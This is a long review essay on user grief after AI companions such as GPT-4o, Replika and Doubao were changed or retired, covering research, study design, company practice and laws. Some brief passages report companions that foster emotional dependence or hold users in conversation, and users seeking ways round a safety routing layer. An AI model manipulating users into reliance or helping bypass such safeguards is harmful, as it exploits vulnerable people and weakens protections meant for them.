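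Empathy averaged 8.73 out of 10 for GPT-4o, 8.80 for o4-mini and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, with no statistically significant difference. The newer models were better at detecting when someone was in danger. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's detection score averaged 3.6 in its second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. However, GPT-4o was better at avoiding advice that should come from a professional.

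Keeman and Keeman's conclusion that users misdiagnosed what had changed is too strong. They tested the smaller GPT-5-mini, not the full GPT-5. All three models scored so close to the maximum for empathy that the test could easily have missed a real difference. The scoring tool also belongs to the first author's company, and nobody has yet checked its scores against human experts' judgement.

Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o was less consistent than GPT-5-mini, and that users remembered GPT-4o's best moments. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and it inspired no comparable campaign. They reply that few people used o4-mini for personal conversation, which is plausible but leaves their explanation untested.

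Even a perfect test of empathy would not measure the user's history with the model. Suppose OpenAI replaces the model behind Ruth's companion, Ellis, after two years. A judge who had never used either version might rate both equally kind. Ruth might agree and still want the old Ellis back, because she was used to its dry humour and the new one keeps using exclamation marks.

### Later withdrawals

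In October 2025, Character.AI banned users under 18 after lawsuits alleged that its chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) calls the ban a much-needed intervention but notes that several users described it as "absolute hell".

The removals in China on 15 July 2026 affected two of the country's largest chatbots, Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* reports that Qwen shut down its companions at once. Doubao gave users three months to move theirs to a sister app, Maoxiang, before deleting them permanently on 15 October. *Loving Something Unsupervised*, an essay that draws on a report in The Economist, describes a 27-year-old woman who quit her job when she learned that her companion would be removed.

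Moving a companion to another platform didn't always preserve what users valued in it. A woman surnamed Chen had exchanged more than 35,000 messages with a Doubao companion based on her ex-boyfriend. She moved its data to Maoxiang and paid for another version on a third platform, but neither felt the same. Another user, surnamed Tang, had used Doubao to develop her own fictional characters. She was also "shocked and helpless" when the notice came, though she had mainly lost a good tool for writing stories. She gave up on Maoxiang because it had advertisements and her characters kept slipping out of role.

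### Losing part of oneself

Sixth Tone also interviewed Li, a 24-year-old postgraduate whose companion was the video game character Scaramouche. After he disappeared, the article reports, she felt hollow, "as if something inside her was missing". This is one of the clearest descriptions of a loss of self in any of these cases, though the words are the reporter's. Among the posts Lai quotes, the closest to this is a farewell to GPT-4o that ends, "My home. My soul. And my faith in humanity." But "my soul" could be an endearment, since the writer was addressing the model as "my love".

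Naito, Lai and Wu had no category for people who said they had lost part of themselves, so we can't say how common such statements are. Naito would probably have counted them as attachment, and Wu as relational loss. Lai's nearest category, which covered 9.6% of posts, was for users who said the model made them feel valued, confident or understood. These posts describe what GPT-4o had done for people's view of themselves, but we can't tell from them whether that view changed when the model was gone.

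Li told Sixth Tone that her companion, Scaramouche, had pulled her out of self-doubt and made her realise that she was "a worthy person". If she had stopped believing this about herself after he disappeared, that would be the kind of change in self-concept that researchers would need to show. The article doesn't report that she did, so she may have kept the belief and lost only the companion.

When users did write about identity, they usually meant the companion's. One of the users Lai quotes said of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". De Freitas and colleagues use the term "identity discontinuity" for a user's judgement that a companion is no longer the same individual after a change. A user can make that judgement without becoming less sure of their own identity.

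### Blaming the company

Users mostly blamed companies for these changes and defended their companions. One user even defended the replacement, writing of GPT-5, "It's not its fault that OpenAI is greedy." Of the 598 replies to other accounts in Lai's sample, 231 went to Altman and 60 to OpenAI. In Wu's larger set, 27,560 posts made a specific demand. The most common demand was for the company to explain itself or take responsibility (46%), followed by keeping or restoring GPT-4o (42%). Only 1% asked for compensation or a similar remedy.

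Much of the anger was about having no say. Lai found language about rights or consent in 28% of posts that mentioned losing a choice, compared with 15% of other posts. Such language appeared in about half of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed". Language about grief and friendship was not significantly more common in posts about lost choice, so the people protesting about their rights weren't necessarily the ones most attached to the model. In November 2025, an OpenAI employee unhelpfully posted of GPT-4o, "I hope it dies soon."

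Some users, however, still saw the software as someone who could treat them badly. Some Replika users described their companion's new behaviour as "sexual rejection", as if the companion had made the decision, and one user accused GPT-5 of "ignoring user emotions".

Users could blame the company without including the companion in the self. People often make excuses for a partner they include in the self, but drivers also blame the manufacturer when an update ruins their car. Posts under #keep4o were especially likely to blame the company, because the hashtag was a demand addressed to OpenAI, and anyone who thought that GPT-4o itself was at fault had no reason to campaign for it.

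### The users who didn't post

Public posts are weak evidence of how ordinary users reacted. Wu's posts came from 6,270 accounts, or about one for every 80,000 of the 500 million weekly ChatGPT users that OpenAI had reported in spring 2025. A few enthusiasts also wrote a large share of the posts. In Lai's sample, ten of the 381 accounts wrote 28% of them, and one posted 79 times in nine days.

Users who didn't post under #keep4o may still have cared about the change. Most people don't post on X about anything, and someone who expects ridicule for loving a chatbot has a good reason to grieve in private. Others were pleased with the change. Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o*, which looked at reactions on several platforms, notes that a large proportion of users praised GPT-5 as more professional and capable, and those users are unlikely to have used the hashtag.

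Users may also exaggerate grief or outrage when writing for an audience, particularly during a campaign, as Lai points out. Away from campaigns, many complaints are mundane. *Technically Love* (2026) sorted Reddit posts about AI romance by topic and found 169 complaining about filters and policies and 133 about updates, but also 148 about faulty companions and 118 about technical problems with Character.AI, such as the site failing to load.

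None of these studies measured the same people's self-concepts before and after the loss, which is a more basic limitation. Researchers had time to do this in some cases. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before it retired GPT-4o in February 2026, and Doubao's users had three months before the final deletion. Before and after each loss, researchers could have asked a broad sample of users, including those who never post, how clearly they saw themselves.

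## Whether the distress is loss of self, of a partner or of a service

A Replika user who was miserable in February 2023 may have lost a service she had paid for, a partner she loved or part of her self-concept. Public posts are a poor guide to which, since "I'm lost without him" could describe any of these losses. But the three explanations lead to different predictions, some of which researchers have tested, mainly on people whose human relationships had ended.

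Suppose OpenAI retires the model behind Ellis. If Ruth has lost a service, we would expect her to be angry, want her money back, and recover once she finds another chatbot that drafts letters just as well and is equally good company at midnight. If she has lost a partner, we would expect her to yearn for Ellis in particular, look for ways to get it back, and grieve when she can't. An equally kind chatbot would be little comfort, just as meeting a man as kind as her husband wouldn't console a widow.

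If Ruth has lost part of herself, she should become less sure what she is like (lower self-concept clarity) and describe herself in fewer ways. She might stop calling herself funny, for instance, because Ellis was the only one she joked with.

Some of these signs overlap. PsyPost reports a study in which confusion about identity after a breakup helped explain why people wanted an ex-partner back, so Ruth might yearn for Ellis because she no longer knew who she was. Grief can also make people unsure who they are. *Digital Doppelgängers, Human Relationships, and Practical Identity* describes bereaved parents who feel "like a parent and not like a parent simultaneously". A fall in the clarity of Ruth's self-concept would therefore not prove that Ellis had been part of it. Better evidence would be that, among users who felt equally close to their companions, clarity fell most in those whose companions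 had added most to their self-concepts.

### Breakups and the self-concept

In two studies of human breakups, Lewandowski, Aron and colleagues (2006, *Losing a self-expanding relationship*) asked people to recall a relationship that had recently ended. The more the relationship had expanded their sense of self, the more the breakup had shrunk their working self-concept, meaning the beliefs about themselves that they currently had in mind. This held even after accounting for how close the couple had been. A third study, which used priming (prompting people to think about something before they answer), supported the same conclusion.

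The first two studies relied on memory, and someone who feels diminished after a breakup may remember the relationship as more enriching than it was. The result still matters for chatbots, because studies of users' overlap with them have mostly measured closeness. If human relationships are a guide, predicting what a user would lose with a companion would also require knowing what she had gained from it.

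Slotter, Gardner and Finkel also studied the clarity of people's self-concept in *Who am I without you?* (2010). Students reported moderate changes in things such as their appearance and values after a breakup, according to Live Science's *Breakups Cloud Sense of Self, Study Finds*. The researchers also read 76 online diaries and found that people who wrote about a breakup used words such as "confuse" and "bewilder" more often than people who wrote about other events. North by Northwestern's *Breaking up is hard to do* reports that the people who wrote about a breakup also used fewer different terms to describe themselves in their "About Me" sections.

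The most useful of these studies followed 69 first-year students for six months, with questionnaires every other week. More than a third of their relationships, about 25, ended. Students' self-concept clarity was lower after a breakup, and lower clarity predicted distress even after accounting for the other factors the researchers measured. The number of breakups is small, but the researchers questioned the same people before and after.

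Confusion about the self may contribute to distress as well as result from it. Mason, Law and colleagues followed people for eight weeks in *Facing a breakup* and found that poorer recovery of the self-concept came before poorer well-being. People who recovered less well also tended to love their ex-partner more, which could explain both the poorer recovery and the poorer well-being.

People don't lose everything they gained from a partner. Branand and colleagues describe research in which people kept the traits they had worked to maintain. If Ruth learned to write firm letters by arguing over drafts with Ellis, she should still see herself as someone who can write them after Ellis is gone. If Ellis wrote every letter for her, she may lose that belief when she loses Ellis, which would make her self-concept smaller but more accurate.

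A breakup also disrupts shared friendships, weekends and holiday plans, and people share few of these with a chatbot. Losing a chatbot should therefore disturb most users' self-concept less than a breakup would.

### Mourning and disappointment

De Freitas and colleagues tried to distinguish mourning a companion from being disappointed by a product. Their second study surveyed 120 Replika users, recruited with the help of Replika's chief executive, of whom 49% saw their Replika as a partner. Participants imagined that each of seven things had ceased to exist: their Replika, a pet, and their favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant and car. The researchers first asked them to rate how disappointed and frustrated they would be, so that they wouldn't use the questions about mourning to express mere annoyance. The researchers then asked whether they would mourn the loss and whether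 life would have less meaning.

Replika users expected to mourn the loss of their Replika (64.0 on a 100-point scale) more than that of anything else they were asked about except a pet (74.8). Their favourite brand scored 46.6. Expected disappointment differed less between the items, averaging 74.9 for Replika, 63.8 for the brand and 81.4 for the pet. Users expected to be about as disappointed at losing their favourite app (75.4) as at losing Replika.

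That last comparison is the most informative. Participants expected to mourn Replika more than an app whose loss would disappoint them equally, which suggests that it was not just another good app to them. But they were predicting their feelings, which people often do badly, and a score of 46.6 for mourning a brand suggests that they used the scale rather loosely. Someone who had lost part of herself might also agree that life had less meaning. The study is therefore better evidence that the loss is not purely commercial than that users lose a partner rather than part of themselves.

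### Updates that users imagined

To test cause and effect, De Freitas and colleagues' fourth study asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update after which their companion either stayed the same or turned cold and rejected their attempts to hang out. Some people in each group also read that they could return to the original.

In the fifth study, 302 people imagined either no change to the companion or one of two improvements. One improvement gave it better language skills. The other let it talk to thousands more users at once and fall in love with more of them, so that it was "deeply in love" with over 600 others. The table gives the average mourning scores.

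| Study | Imagined update | Mourning, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth | No change | 8.5 |
| Fourth | No change, original available | 16.2 |
| Fourth | Colder companion | 50.6 |
| Fourth | Colder companion, original available | 39.0 |
| Fifth | No change | 13.9 |
| Fifth | Better language skills | 21.4 |
| Fifth | In love with over 600 other users | 40.0 |

When the companion had turned cold, being able to restore the original reduced mourning by about 12 points, but people still mourned much more than if nothing had changed. They may have felt that a rejection would spoil the relationship even if the company reversed it. Or they may have answered with the cold version in mind because they had just read about it. Among people whose companion hadn't changed, the offer of the original slightly increased mourning, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden change.

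Restoring the original chatbot can't show whether a user's distress came from losing a service, a partner or part of the self. If Ruth got the old Ellis back, she would recover the service, the partner and any part of her self-concept that depended on Ellis. To test whether she missed only the service, researchers would have to offer her a different chatbot that was just as good.

The results of the fifth study are harder to explain as distress over losing a service, because participants agreed that both updates made the companion more capable. The update that improved its language skills increased mourning by only 7.5 points, while the one after which it had hundreds of other lovers increased mourning by 26. People seem to have reacted as they would to an unfaithful partner, though "jealousy" may describe their reaction better than "mourning".

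These were reactions to a paragraph of text, and in the fourth study most participants paid nothing for their companion. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey, from the same research, of users soon after Replika's real change in 2023. People who thought their companion's identity had changed more also mourned more and reported worse mental health. The survey can't show which came first, because grief may make users more likely to say that the companion has gone.

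### Whose identity has changed

In both experiments, identity discontinuity helped to explain why an update caused mourning. Participants answered only six questions, two each on mourning, the value of the app and whether the companion was still the same, so this finding is about the companion's identity and not the user's.

The idea comes from research on how people decide whether someone is still the same person. People give more weight to moral character and personality than to memories, including when they judge a relative with a neurodegenerative disease. A woman whose husband has become cruel through illness may say he isn't the man she married, yet have no doubt about who she is.

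Identity discontinuity is not specific to partners, either. In the experiments, it also helped explain why people valued the app less after an update. Someone may complain that a favourite biscuit isn't the same after a recipe change without ever having thought of it as a friend.

### Attachment and its critics

De Freitas uses attachment theory to explain why losing a companion hurts. He argues that users show all four signs of attachment: they keep the companion close, suffer when they lose it, turn to it for comfort and draw confidence from it in the rest of their lives. If so, their distress should take the form of longing and searching. In Reddit posts about the Replika and GPT-5 updates, users who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to want it restored and to express poor mental health.

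Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on Replika's forum and from 20% to 33% on ChatGPT's. We would expect a larger rise on Replika's forum if more of its users had lost a partner. But Replika had removed a feature abruptly, while OpenAI had advertised its new model in advance, so the companies' conduct may also explain the difference.

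Cheng Yu, whom 姜 interviewed after the removals in China, fits the attachment account well. She runs a hotpot restaurant in Shandong and often works until nearly one in the morning. A month after her companion, Ai Rui, disappeared, she cut her hand while chopping vegetables and didn't notice. If Ai Rui had still been there, Cheng would have sent it a photo of the wound and waited for it to comfort her. At night she rereads their old messages until she falls asleep.

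Other researchers think "attachment" is too strong a word. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review, led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, of 12 studies. The reviewers accept that people form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but conclude that the studies do not show true attachment or a distinct addiction.

*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads* (Khan and Blagrove, 2026) uses six conditions for attachment, drawn from the psychologist Mary Ainsworth. A bond has to last, matter emotionally, make the person want to stay close, cause distress at unwanted separation and be with a particular figure whom another can't replace. It counts as attachment only if the person also seeks security from that figure and uses it as a base from which to explore. Grief over a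 lost companion, like the sadness Kirk and colleagues measured when each week's chats ended, meets only the condition of distress at separation.

Khan and Blagrove want behavioural tests of attachment. Researchers who study bonds in animals let an animal choose between its partner and a stranger, because an animal that approaches its partner may just like company. Time together isn't enough evidence either. In an early study of infants, the person a baby became attached to was not reliably the one who did most of the daily care, so Ruth's two years of evenings with Ellis don't prove that she is attached to it. If she were frightened and chose Ellis over an equally kind chatbot, that would be better evidence, and would also count against the idea that she only wanted a service.

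Much of the evidence that companions comfort people doesn't meet this standard. De Freitas cites an experiment in which talking with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking with a human stranger. People aren't attached to strangers, so such comfort needn't involve attachment. Even so, the critics mainly object to the word "attachment". Ruth could grieve for Ellis as a particular friend without meeting all six conditions.

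### Grief that others don't recognise

Cheng Yu had told nobody about Ai Rui, so nobody offered her condolences. Psychologists call grief that other people don't acknowledge "disenfranchised grief". *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies of altered or lost companions and argues that a lack of recognition isolates users and worsens their distress. That is plausible, but half of the studies were purely qualitative and none was a randomised trial. The review concludes only that users' descriptions resemble those of breakups or disenfranchised grief.

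They also discuss ambiguous loss, in which it isn't clear whether someone is gone. A companion may keep its name and face after an update but no longer sound like itself. *"Death" of a Chatbot* found that users who thought a change was reversible could get trapped in repeated attempts to fix it. These attempts are hard to interpret because a customer troubleshooting a product and a bereaved person searching for a partner might try the same things.

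People whose grief is not recognised by others may also describe their loss as more commercial than it is, so some of those who demand refunds may be grieving. Ruth, for example, could more easily tell her colleagues that OpenAI had ruined a product she paid for than that she was mourning Ellis.

### Which explanation fits best

For people who treated a chatbot as a friend or partner, the present evidence fits the loss of a partner better than the loss of self or of a service. They expected to mourn the chatbot more than an app they would be equally disappointed to lose, and improvements to the chatbot upset them most when the changes threatened the relationship. Some also rejected copies. Cheng Yu didn't try to move Ai Rui to another platform, and Chen, who did move her companion, found that it didn't feel the same. Users' longing for GPT-4o would be further evidence if its successors were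 as empathetic as Keeman and Keeman's tests suggest.

Few people who posted about Doubao's closure seem to have wanted just a functional substitute. *After the lights go out* (Ling and Zou, 2026) followed 114 accounts on the Chinese platform Weibo from the announcement until 11 days after the closure. Of the 1,779 posts made after the closure, 290 discussed saving records, 199 discussed moving the companion elsewhere and only 16 discussed finding a functional substitute. Accounts that had used more language about companionship or farewell before the closure posted more about rebuilding the companion afterwards. However, the search terms included words for saving and moving, which may have inflated those counts. People who had found a good substitute also had little reason to post.

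In a post that opens *"Death" of a Chatbot*, a married man describes deleting an app because he was spending too much time role-playing as a prince with a female knight who protected him. "I know she was just lines of code," he wrote, but he felt empty without her. His distress is hard to explain as dissatisfaction with a service, because no company had taken anything from him and he could presumably have reinstalled the app. It is less clear whether he missed the knight as a partner or missed who he was as the prince.

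The loss of a service probably explains more of the distress among people who use a chatbot mainly for work, though some of them may not be distressed at all. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day. Most (84.4%) used AI chiefly for productivity, and the 14-day group became slightly less lonely. But participants had agreed to stop and knew they could start again, so they hadn't lost anything permanently.

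*Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* raises another possibility, that some users go through withdrawal, as in an addiction. Another chatbot might then relieve the craving, so recovery with a substitute wouldn't prove that someone had lost only a service.

Researchers have barely tested whether users lose part of themselves. They asked about mourning and counted words for sadness and anger, so they were bound to find more evidence of grief than of confusion about the self. Based on research on breakups, such confusion is plausible in users whose self-image had changed because of their companions, and these users would probably grieve as well.

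### A study of a scheduled retirement

Researchers could test all three explanations when a company plans to retire a model, but only if they began collecting data before the announcement. Users who know that a companion is going may already be grieving, and Ling and Zou found only three posts with relational language from before Doubao's announcement, too few for a baseline. Researchers would therefore need to survey users of several companions every month or so, whether or not a company planned to close one. Users whose companions stayed the same would be the comparison group.

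Each survey would include the Self-Concept Clarity Scale, which has 12 statements about, for example, having "a clear sense of who I am". *Supporting People Who Have Lost a Close Person by Bereavement or Separation*, a trial protocol, includes the same scale, so researchers could compare chatbot users with people who had lost a spouse. Participants would also describe themselves in their own words. Raters who didn't know which participants had lost their companion would count the distinct terms and judge how far each person seemed to have lost their sense of self. In *With or without you?* (2018), a study of marital separation, judges' ratings of loss of self were associated with distress even after accounting for what people reported about themselves.

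A baseline would make the study much more sensitive, because clarity is fairly stable. *The Developmental Trajectory and Influencing Factors of Self-Concept Clarity in Chinese Adolescents* cites a meta-analysis in which earlier and later scores correlated at 0.75. With that correlation, changes in people's scores vary less than the scores themselves:

standard deviation of change = √(2 × (1 − 0.75)) × standard deviation of scores ≈ 0.71 × standard deviation of scores

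If losing a companion lowers self-concept clarity by a fifth of a standard deviation, researchers would need about 200 people who had lost a companion and 200 who hadn't to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. This assumes they measured clarity both before and after the loss. If they measured it only afterwards, they would need nearly 400 people in each group.

After the retirement, the researchers would randomly assign users who had lost a companion to three groups. The first would get an unfamiliar chatbot that independent judges had rated equal to the old one, the second would get a companion rebuilt from the old persona and chat history, and the third would wait a month before choosing either chatbot. If users had lost a service, the unfamiliar chatbot should end most of their anger and distress. If they had lost a partner, they should keep yearning for the old companion, and only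 a rebuilt one they accepted as the same individual should help much.

If users had lost part of themselves, self-concept clarity should fall most in those who had gained most from the companion, even after researchers accounted for closeness. This fall should also come before the distress peaks. An unfamiliar chatbot that laughed at Ruth's jokes might then help her start to describe herself as funny again, even while she still missed Ellis.

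## What companies and lawmakers do about model changes and dependence

When *"Death" of a Chatbot* came out in February 2026, its researchers knew of no major platform that had deliberately designed how a companion should end. The paper draws on about 800 Reddit posts about companions that users had lost or given up, and proposes ways for companies to make endings less painful. The researchers had not tested these proposals with users, so the case for each depends on whether it addresses a cause of the distress.

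### Notice, overlap and going back

Advance notice gives users time to save their chats, say goodbye and look for an alternative. It has ranged from a week for Soulmate to three months for Doubao. Nobody has shown that longer notice leads to less grief, and it may only make the grief start earlier.

Notice is also of limited use to Ruth if she can't try the new version of Ellis before the old one goes. The researchers suggest running both models side by side for a while. Software companies have a similar custom for retiring interfaces. Wu cites research recommending that they first mark an interface as outdated, tell developers what to use instead, and remove it only later.

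A month with access to both versions would show Ruth whether the new one writes letters to her landlord just as well, if that is mainly what she needs. If she loves Ellis, the month would mostly give her more time with Ellis. In either case she would have some say in when she switched, which many GPT-4o users were angry not to have. Wu reports that OpenAI later acknowledged that some users had needed more time to adapt and had preferred the old model's conversational style.

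*"Death" of a Chatbot* also proposes a "sunset mode", in which the companion tells the user about the coming change. This might be kinder than a company announcement. But De Freitas predicts that attached users will find it hard to leave a companion that claims to be distressed, so a badly written sunset message could sound like a plea for rescue.

A permanent option to go back to an earlier version would do more for users who want one particular companion, although people who imagined having it still expected to mourn. The company would also have to keep the right version. Developers who use OpenAI's models through its programming interface can choose dated versions that don't change. Wu found that the latest dated version of GPT-4o was from November 2024, and that no dated version matched the later one ChatGPT's users had known. Someone who rebuilt Ellis on the dated version might therefore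 get a companion that was almost right, which could be harder to bear than one that was plainly different.

### Records that comfort and records that tempt

The researchers want companies to let users export their conversations in an open, readable format, because people often cope with a loss by making sense of what it meant to them. Ruth could reread her conversation from the night before her tribunal hearing, as she might reread old letters.

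Many users would also use the same files to try to bring the companion back. In the Reddit posts, they often described the companion as separate from the company's software. One wrote, "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid" (another companion app). For people who think this way, an export is a way to move the companion to another app. It can also keep them trying to recover a companion they have lost. One user repeatedly loaded an archive of letters and conversations into a chatbot, knowing that the companion would "glitch, and die again", and felt unable to stop.

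The researchers think that clear, final endings would prevent such cycles. But Luka and OpenAI both reversed their decisions, and users who have seen this happen have good reason to doubt the next announcement that a companion is gone for good.

### Designing a goodbye

Users who ended the relationship themselves seemed to reach closure more easily than those whose companion had been changed by a company. One user who ended the relationship had set strict rules with another AI assistant, including no last message and no replacement character. The researchers infer that companies should help people choose an ending, and they drew sample screens to show how.

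In these designs the companion is a small cloud, which users would expect to drift away eventually. When a user reports progress, such as contacting a friend despite social anxiety, the app invites them to think about finishing. On another screen, the cloud suggests ending and tells the user that "the things you practiced here" will leave with them. The app then lists what they have achieved with other people, such as conversations they started.

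That list is the proposal most relevant to self-concept, because reminding Ruth that she learned to write firm letters might help her keep believing it without Ellis. But if Ellis wrote all the letters, the reminder would be false praise.

The evidence for designed goodbyes is weak. People who decide to leave may already be less attached or have more support, and a farewell screen can't give users either advantage. The study is also inconsistent. Its text describes people who chose the ending, or thought it final, as more likely to move on, but its summary table lists repeated attempts to fix things as a frequent response in those groups too. A companion that suggests ending the relationship may also feel to the user like a partner breaking up with them. Users expressed moderate to intense emotion in posts about breakups that the companion seemed to start.

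### Cooler companions

Companies can also try to prevent strong bonds from forming. Wu reports that OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. Kirk and colleagues' trial gives this approach some support, but the topic of conversation affected reliance more than the chatbot's warmth did. Making a chatbot more reserved might therefore leave much of the reliance in place if people still discussed their marriages with it every night.

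Making a companion's manner cooler might stop new users from becoming dependent, but the users already most attached to it have the most to lose. For Ruth, this would be the change she fears. A company could apply the new manner only to new accounts, but its most dependent users would then keep the version that encouraged their dependence.

*"Death" of a Chatbot* recommends that companies assess how users are likely to experience an update or safety measure before releasing it. Such an assessment wouldn't remove the conflict, but Luka might have learned from it that users would interpret a filter as a rejection.

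### What the laws require

California, New York and China have passed rules specifically for companion chatbots. The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the duties in the New York State Senate's *Section 1701* (2025) and *Section 1702* (2025), and China's interim measures, which took effect on 15 July 2026. The entries for China are based on a translation by a Japanese law firm, City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

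| | California (SB 243) | New York (2025 law) | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders that it is AI | When a reasonable person would think it human; every three hours for known minors | For everyone, at the start (once a day is enough) and every three hours | For everyone, with pop-ups for users who seem too dependent |
| Dependence | No rule | No rule | Services must not induce it by pandering to users, or aim to replace social contact |
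| Minors | Break reminders and limits on sexual content | No separate rule | No virtual partners or relatives; parents must consent to other companions for under-14s |
| Self-harm | A protocol that refers users to crisis services | A protocol that refers users to crisis services | Providers must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| Ending a service | No rule | No rule | Advance notice, or a prompt announcement if that is impossible |

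Reminders that a companion is not human correct a belief that few attached users seem to hold. The users in Sahandi and Banks's analysis averaged about 47 minutes a day, so many would rarely see a reminder that appears only after three hours. Reminders might still prompt someone who has been talking since midnight to go to bed. China also requires a usage-time notice after every two hours of continuous use.

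SB 243 defines a companion chatbot by its ability to meet social needs and sustain a relationship. It excludes software used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so general assistants could fall under it. Users injured because an operator broke the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. They don't have to report on dependence or on distress after an update, so the reports will contain little about what happens when a company changes a companion.

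### The Chinese rules

China's measures address more of the problems that researchers have found. Providers must let users leave easily and must not keep them by continuing the conversation. Replies such as Jessie's promise of one more thing in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment would appear to break this rule. Users also have a right to copy and delete their chat records, but this does not give them the model that produced the replies, and may not give them a persona that somebody else wrote.

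The measures require providers to carry out a safety assessment when new technology significantly changes a service. *"Death" of a Chatbot* proposes a similar assessment, but the contents required by the measures include emergency procedures, training data and complaint handling, and not grief. The measures also do not specify how much notice users must get before a service ends.

The ban on virtual partners covers only minors, yet Qwen and Doubao removed adults' companions too. The rule against inducing dependence is vague and applies to everyone, so the companies may have decided that companions weren't worth the legal risk. The maximum fine is small for firms of their size, about $30,000 according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), but authorities can also order a provider to stop the service. The rules were meant to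 reduce emotional harm, but they were followed by the sudden loss of companions that they did not clearly forbid.

The measures also encourage companionship services for older people, so the government evidently doesn't regard all such bonds as harmful. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* ("Precision regulation of humanlike AI interaction services"), the legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) argue that the measures use too simple a standard to identify vulnerable users and should consider their mental state. Considering mental state would help a grieving forty-year-old whom age-based rules would miss. But companies would have to monitor users' moods closely, and many users confide in a companion because they think nobody is judging them.

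### New limits for minors

American lawmakers have set the strictest limits for children. On 28 October 2026, New York's governor signed a second law, effective 1 January 2027, that bans a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18. According to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026), the banned features include building emotional dependency, and penalties can reach $25,000. Before the signing, the law firm Fox Rothschild described the bill as barring outputs that imply a relationship with the user, make emotional appeals or flatter. Unlike a reminder, these limits change how the chatbot behaves, and so how a bond forms.

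A New York law will require chatbot providers to check users' ages and offer at least one method that works without government identification, LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Child safety groups such as Common Sense Media supported the bill. The Business Council of New York State objected that its definition of a chatbot was so broad that it would in effect ban minors from essential online tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Most people who use AI for company use a general assistant, so a definition that left out general assistants would miss most of this use. But including them might keep teenagers from getting help with homework.

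The penalties under New York's law may include shutting down a chatbot and destroying data, according to Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. If a court ordered both without a transition period, users who had done nothing wrong might lose a companion and its records at the same time.

California added to SB 243 in September 2026 with a law named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him advice about it. The law sets time limits for minors and requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). OpenAI supported it. Time limits reduce how much teenagers use a companion chatbot, but teenagers could still be very attached to one they use for only half an hour a day.

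### Continuity and dependence

Wu argues that a newer model doesn't replace an older one unless it preserves what users valued, and that companies should consider this before retiring a model. Such continuity would prevent the loss altogether for someone like Ruth, at least while the company survived.

The best argument against keeping old models is that some are worse at protecting people. In Keeman and Keeman's test, GPT-4o was worse than the newer models at recognising danger. Keeping it available for its most devoted users would have left them exposed to that weakness, and they may be the people who confided in it most. Keeping the same model may also deepen dependence, since each year adds shared history and habits built around the companion. That is plausible, but nobody has compared users who kept an old model with similar users who had to switch.

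One compromise is to keep the old model but send dangerous conversations to a safer one. OpenAI began doing something like this in September 2025. Some users then described their companions as "trapped behind the Safety Layer" and looked for ways round it. They felt that their companions failed them when they most wanted them, because the companions changed character whenever the users were upset.

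Steering users towards other people raises a different objection. *"Death" of a Chatbot* proposes that companions act as bridges to human relationships, but acknowledges that some users have no one to turn to. A prompt to ring a friend would have been little use to Cheng Yu, the restaurant owner who had told nobody about her companion. Other users told their companion about their sexuality or gender because it wasn't safe to tell anyone nearby. One user realised through a companion that they were transgender, came out, and then ended the relationship with the companion to live more fully offline. If the app had pushed this person towards their existing friends sooner, they might have lost the place where they worked out their gender.

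Letting users decide would be less paternalistic, but many might choose the most flattering companion, as people did in Ibrahim and colleagues' research.
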